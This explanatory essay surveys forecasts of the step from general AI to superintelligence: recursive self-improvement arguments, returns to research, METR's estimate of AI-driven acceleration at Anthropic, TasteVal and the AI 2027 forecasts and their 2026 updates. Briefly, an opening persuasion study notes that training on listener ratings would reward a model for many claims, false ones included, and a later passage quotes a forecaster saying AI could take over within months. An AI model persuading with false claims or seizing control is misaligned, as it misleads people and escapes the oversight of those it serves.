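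AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of factual claims AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. In Bostrom's terms, AI was superhuman in speed but not in quality.

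Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had made things up. Because of this evaluation problem, a company that trained a model on listeners' ratings would reward it for making many claims, with almost no penalty for false ones.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision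 about donating.

These results contradict the idea that expert persuaders are already as good as anyone could be. They do not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because supporting a policy or giving a few pence to charity is very different from acting against one's own interests. The conversations were also only in writing and between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage might not extend to speech, or to persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as friends and doctors.

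## Rising research costs and AI that does AI research

A general AI could also do AI research. If it helps to build a better AI, that AI may speed up the research further. But research problems tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The length of the step from general AI to superintelligence depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the effort needed for each new improvement.

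### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would do this better than people, so it could design machines better than itself, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that an explosion need not follow if improvements become harder to find, or if research has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

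In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the premise that Good needed. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after fifty generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be measured this way. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good's argument is consistent with both.

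Chalmers thought it unlikely that the gains would shrink. He argued that even a fairly small advantage in design ability, such as Alan Turing's over an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. His example is weaker evidence about a long series of improvements, in which each generation of AI must find an improvement that the last one missed.

Nick Bostrom expressed the contest as a formula in *Superintelligence*:

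rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. Once an AI does most of this work, optimization power rises in proportion to the AI's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, the two effects cancel and ability rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The formula can't be used to forecast progress until someone measures how recalcitrance changes.

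### Why research gets more expensive

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the growing research effort needed for progress. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The chip industry kept up that pace, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher also fell in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

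The philosopher David Thorstad draws on this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that nobody has justified the assumption that the growth of machine intelligence would keep accelerating. One slow step can delay a whole research process, and hardware faces physical and financial limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess. An intelligence explosion would be an extraordinary event, so he thinks people who predict one need much stronger evidence than they have given.

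The point about chess depends on the scale, since linear growth in Elo ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

Moore's law also looks less discouraging when we compare the growth in research effort with the growth in results. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up enormously, even though each improvement took more work than the last. The growing difficulty of research therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only if the effort each improvement requires grows faster than the effort each improvement makes available.

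### How returns to research set the pace

Tom Davidson and others who study AI takeoff capture this contest in one number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If I is all the research so far and S is software efficiency, meaning how much a company's AI can do with each unit of computing power, then with suitable units:

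S = I^r

Doubling I makes the software four times as efficient if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. To double S, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so:

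time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1 the extra work and the extra speed cancel, and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | About 9,000 years |
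| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 27 years |
| 1.0 | Equal | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | About 15 months |

At r = 0.7 the tenth doubling alone takes more than seven years, while at r = 1.2 it takes about two months. If growth continued at r = 1.2 without slowing, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that AI might grow like this to Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer who discussed it in 1985. They expect frictions to slow any real system long before it reaches infinity, so its growth would follow an S-shaped curve.

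Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Nobody knows whether getting from general AI to superintelligence would take more or less than that, so the table gives the time for this fixed amount of software progress.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year. For research input, they average the growth in researchers and in computing power for experiments, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Both have also roughly tripled each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

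Other measurements of software progress give higher or lower values of r. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list, estimates range from 1.5 times a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research input triples each year, the lower estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the higher one about 2.1. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a wider range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. According to the table, the corresponding times range from 15 months to 9,000 years. The 9,000-year figure is so large partly because the model holds the supply of chips fixed and leaves out human researchers. With r at 0.4, people and new chips would provide most of the progress.

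The method also assumes that efficiency and research input have each grown at a steady rate. That was roughly true until recently, when AI's own work became a large new input. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on what companies spend on AI's research work. If they are undercounting research input, the true r is lower than their estimate.

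Past software progress may also have been faster because computing power was growing. Some methods save far more computation in large models than in small ones, so researchers benefit from them only because companies keep building larger models. A company with a fixed number of chips could not count on such gains.

The assumption that AI's research output doubles whenever software efficiency doubles also needs evidence. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r = 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research output for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, so each point must raise output by about 15 percent.

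Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research output by only about half, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But they see signs that the 9 percent is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

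### Experiments, chips and development cycles

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI gave a company 100 times as much research labour but no new chips, the effect would depend on how far good judgement can replace experiments. Progress would hardly speed up if every idea needs a test of a fixed size, but it might speed up nearly 100-fold if researchers can learn as much from a few small, well-chosen tests.

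Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could easily replace computing power. The other version accounted for the growing size of frontier models and of the experiments needed to test ideas on them. In that version, labour and computing power were complements, so more labour helped little without more computing power. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

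Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to make their AI better still. This second loop is slower than the software loop because chip factories and power plants take years to build. But it can keep progress going when r is below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it is already happening within individual companies.

r may also fall as the easy gains run out. Some methods have a fixed ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes 50 hours of computing for each of two steps, and AI makes one step 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, so the model is not quite twice as cheap to train, and further work on that step gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven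 progress to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the steps that AI cannot yet improve.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the end of such a spurt. He divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if this ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. In his example, capability (x) has a ceiling of 1, general AI arrives at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The rate at which progress gets harder is 2 / (1 − x), so it rises from 4 at general AI to 10 at superintelligence. If the boost were just large enough to sustain the loop at general AI, it would have to be two and a half times as large to sustain it at superintelligence. The numbers are illustrative, and a new method could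 raise the ceiling, but the example shows how a loop can speed up the approach to general AI and then fade between general AI and superintelligence.

The time needed to build each new model also limits the speed of the loop. A discovery speeds up later research only once a company has trained, tested and deployed a model that uses it. If Burtsev's ratio is 2 and this cycle takes six months, an improvement can at most double every six months, however quickly the researchers work. Burtsev also shows that because companies copy one another, improvements can grow across the industry even if they would fade within any one company.

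Faster software progress might also fail to speed up improvement in many of AI's abilities. The loop requires only the skills used to improve algorithms, and a computer can check the results of many of these. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that these narrow skills could improve faster while broader ones did not, because the broader ones depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Such a system would be superhuman at AI research but still fall short of superintelligence.

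### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

By late 2026 researchers had data from inside an AI company as well as models of the loop. From August to October, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

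The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found that scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast. It suggested that this result might be lower because the earlier Anthropic figures are too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

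METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, though their own forecasting model had not predicted it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

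Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025. One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which coincided with faster progress on most of Epoch AI's measures.

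A speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with almost any value of r. Suppose research input triples every year, and AI suddenly multiplies it by 1.7 and then gets no better. Progress is 1.7 times as fast at first. But r depends on cumulative research, and the total soon catches up with the higher input. A year later, progress is only about 1.16 times as fast as it was before the jump, whatever the value of r. The speed-up lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing. To learn anything about r, METR would need to measure that contribution repeatedly, along with the software gains it produces.

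Burtsev similarly argues that more people and more chips can produce fast progress without a self-sustaining loop, and that a loop that has just become self-sustaining may at first look like ordinary growth.

### How much more a researcher produces

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times as much code is not eight times as much research, so in a July note METR's Thomas Kwa estimated what it was worth. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. He then used a standard economic formula:

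research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other research work, but Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether it replaces more or less. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will have spent less time on it as AI improved. To produce eight times as much code, they must have become about 23 times as fast at coding, which freed time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they will have spent more time on it, and a fivefold gain in coding speed is enough.

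Code quality matters more. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that, and for the likelihood that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they barely need because AI makes it easy or enjoyable. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and stressed that colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

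AI research as a whole speeds up by less than researcher output does, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is roughly the gain in researcher output raised to the power 0.55. By that rule, 2.5 times the output makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times the output. The result agrees with the figure derived from METR's later study of Anthropic, but this is weak support because Greenblatt's exponent is a rough estimate and Anthropic's models improved between the two studies.

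Surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026 the median respondent at Anthropic said AI had quadrupled their output. But in METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

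All these figures describe how much research effort AI adds. Estimating r also requires measuring how much the software improved for each unit of that effort.

### TasteVal

More code helps only if researchers run the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose the right experiments, using eight open-ended problems such as selecting the best training data for a small language model. A person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote all the code and ran the experiments in every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

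Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

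Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results did not improve at a faster rate in the same way. Relative to the experts, it doubled about every 15 months throughout, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good answers. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the test may not require invention.

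The problems were also tidier than real research, since each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck.

The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI models, based on the literature up to 2025, with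 research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on concrete approaches. Both tests score models against human choices, so they would also penalise a model whose judgement was better than ours.

TasteVal helps show how much research AI can get out of a fixed supply of chips, which Cunningham and colleagues had left partly open, though it does not measure r. Since December 2025, efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, a rise of about 15 percent per point. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the result depended on how much a more capable AI workforce is worth compared with a larger one. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain its own acceleration if one ECI point were worth at least as much as 23 percent more AI researchers. Estimates of one point's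 value run from 16 to 35 percent more researchers, so the condition holds over most of the range.

That calculation assumes that results from one chip carry over to experiments on thousands, and that nobody spends money on human researchers. If people still receive a third of the research budget and experiments take more than about 30 percent of it, the loop does not sustain itself anywhere in that range.

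## Forecasts of the time from general AI to superintelligence

Some forecasters have used their answers to these questions about research to estimate dates. One of the most detailed estimates is the takeoff forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. The forecast gives a number for every stage, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which numbers affect the result most.

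### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not use "general AI" as a milestone. They follow AI through four levels of ability:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer. With 5 percent of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.
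- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher, by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers.
- An artificial superintelligence is that far above the best professional at every cognitive task.

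A superhuman coder might still be worse than an ordinary person at many other tasks, so the forecast only roughly covers the step from general AI to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take people without AI's help if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They then estimate the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help.

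| Step | Human-only time: median (80% range) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | Rises from 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | Rises from 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | Rises from 250 to 2,000 |

They also give a 15 percent chance that the first step takes no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher.

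The three medians add up to 118 years. But if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, the median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months later.

### Where the human-only years come from

The four-year estimate is a judgement about what a superhuman coder might still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess two years if it only needs practice on new kinds of training tasks, and about five if the training also takes much more computing power or if someone has to make a scientific discovery first.

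The 19 years come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI's skill at research rises by a fixed factor each time the total amount of research doubles. They estimate that when AI matches the company's median researcher, the total will equal about ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that people would need about five more years to bring AI to the level of the best researcher. The total therefore grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total must grow by that factor twice more:

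15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 = 18.75 years

They assume the last step is one and a half times as large as the one before, so the same formula gives about 80 years. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives a median of 95 years.

The result is very sensitive to the five-year guess. If the guess is ten years, the total doubles from 10 to 20, and the next step takes 20 × 2 × 2 − 20 = 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the guess is 1 to 25 years, which gives anything from 2.3 to about 390 years. The last step multiplies this uncertainty and is itself of uncertain size, so the upper end of the range reaches a million years. They think a million years is probably too high, but that progress on a fixed supply of chips could conceivably slow dramatically before superintelligence.

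### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times as fast as people do now, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways a company could use the extra coding to get more from its chips, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts. Multiplying these gains gave a combined gain of 5.8 times, and they settled on an estimate of 5.

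The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, but they rejected that figure because it felt too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. In one survey, they asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from choosing better experiments.

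Kokotajlo and Lifland get their two largest multipliers by extrapolating these answers beyond the human range. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best person, so they square 3.25 to get roughly 10 and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they multiply by another 8, which gives 2,000.

This assumes that skill at choosing experiments can improve as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this skill varies widely even among top researchers, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 5.5's later lead over the best experts in TasteVal supports the idea that skill can exceed the human level, but a 2.3-fold advantage on eight small problems is much smaller than a multiplier of 250.

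### Redoing the arithmetic

The multiplier rises during each step. Suppose it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, from m at the start of a step to M at the end. Then:

calendar time = human-only years × (1/m − 1/M) / ln(M/m)

For the first step this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.4 years, the same as a constant multiplier of about 10 would give.

| Step | Human-only years | Equivalent constant multiplier | Calendar time |
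|---|---|---|---|
| To superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 10 | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 64 | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 594 | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 | | About 10 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives 13 months instead of 10, mainly because a step can take many years longer than its median but only a few months less.

The last step contains 80 percent of the research but takes less than a fifth of the time, so the forecast depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. The 118 years of work would take about 12 years if the multiplier rose to 10 and stayed there, and about 24 if it never rose above 5.

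A well-known objection is that the multiplier on research speed cannot exceed 10 if a tenth of researchers' time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, however quickly AI does the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers also need less of the slow work. If AI chooses experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many, progress can be ten times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before. The reply is correct in principle, but it relies on the same untested assumption about how far the choice of experiments can improve.

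Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch. Three of them gave a combined estimate of 11.5 human-only years for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected the step to take a year of calendar time, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3, which implies that they expected AI to speed up the work much less.

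### More research in less time

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in their 118-year figure that the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, whereas both grew enormously over the roughly 70 years of AI research so far. Comparing the two periods therefore doesn't show that the step from general AI to superintelligence is somewhat larger than the step to general AI.

A better comparison uses their own calculation, which counts all the research up to AI that matches a company's median researcher as about ten years at the 2025 rate. In that unit, the work from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about twelve times as large as everything before it. In calendar time, 13 months is about one sixty-fifth of 70 years. People could therefore cite this forecast to argue either that the second leap is larger, based on research effort, or that it is smaller, based on calendar time.

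The wide ranges in the inputs produce a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even though they assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

### The December 2025 model

Eight months later, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It moved the median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. The old timelines model did not account for research getting harder, so an AI that doubled the pace of research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. The group also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

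The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 percent less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if AI gets better only at judging which experiments to run. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings still speed up. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly this judgement improves. The group based that estimate on how fast machines have moved through the human range on other measures, but those speeds vary greatly from task to task, as the histories of chess and mathematics show.

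Unlike its predecessor, the model includes growth in the supply of chips, so superintelligence can still arrive when software progress slows. The model gave a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, largely because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

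Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding. He expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge over the following year, and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any one number.

### The updates of 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, on the measures that could be quantified. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

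The forecasts for automated coding then moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which led him to lower the time horizon he thought full automation required, from three years to one.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance of a date after October 2070. All three had worked on the same model with the same data.

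They had also added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up was 2 times in August, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that full automation comes at a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That would take 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. With the 3.6-month doubling time implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would come in November 2027.

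### The November 2026 miss

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario does not reach 1.7 until around April 2027. By this measure, AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. In August the group had judged overall progress to be slower than the scenario's, but that comparison used a broader set of measures, so the two findings are consistent.

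The November update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

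Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched the estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations, which do not let AI speed up its own development any further, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

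The forecast depends heavily on the estimate of 1.7 because it keeps only the runs that match it. METR put the total acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that, as METR guessed, the speed-up from AI is between 1.2 and 2.4 times. A true value near 1.2 would have been much less unlikely under the August model and would give little reason to discard most of its runs.

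Lifland and colleagues were not sure what had gone wrong in the model. The first possible cause they list is how it treats AI coding at the stage when the work is nearly, but not fully, automated. In December 2025 they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would help at that stage, partly to correct the bug. The error they suspect therefore concerns the period before the second leap. Finding it would improve the forecast of when takeoff starts but leave the estimates for the later steps as uncertain as before.

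### Older surveys and estimates

Before 2025, most estimates of the time from general AI to superintelligence came from surveys. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including some of the most cited AI researchers, to suppose that machines could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30. The median answers of the 170 people who replied were 10 and 75 percent. Among the most cited researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

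Later surveys used a stricter starting point, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after reaching that point. In 2022 the median was a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better at all professions within 30 years of it. These surveys are dated because they were done before ChatGPT existed, and they recorded probabilities without the reasoning behind them. They do show that only a minority of researchers at the time expected a takeoff of about a year.

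Tom Davidson, whose work on returns to research Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on, estimated in 2023 that the step from general AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because general AI would supply a huge number of new AI researchers. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe his report, he gave a 65 percent chance that software progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. In the median case, this would multiply effective compute by 100 to 1,000. That is only two to three years' growth at the recent rate of tenfold a year, so his estimate also assumes that reaching superintelligence doesn't take much more growth than that.

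Prediction platforms give dates mostly for general AI. In December 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where anyone can make predictions, gave even odds of general AI by 2030. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel put it at 2050. The panel's question is whether more than half its members will agree that general AI exists, so the answer depends on their definitions as well as on the technology. Metaculus has also asked how long superintelligence will take after general AI, but it cannot score the answers until both exist.

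### Other forecasts after METR's report

METR's report led many people besides the AI Futures Project to revise their forecasts in November 2026. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collected several of them. Paul Christiano, who had once argued for a slow takeoff, said that AI was on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought such a system would quickly lead to superintelligence, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

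The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with his position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could soon match top experts in every other field, because it would need data that only those fields can supply. METR's report contains no evidence about whether it could.

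Kokotajlo and Lifland also said little about it in their 2025 forecast. They assumed that an AI extremely good at AI research would easily acquire most other skills, so they treated extending its ability to every other cognitive task as a step only about half as large as going from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. If Tadepalli is right, that step could take longer than all the others, and better AI researchers would do little to shorten it.

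A model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much such an assumption can matter. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research judgement into two skills. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check. The second is predicting whether an improvement on a test will be useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, this happens in February 2029. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to choose between these dates.

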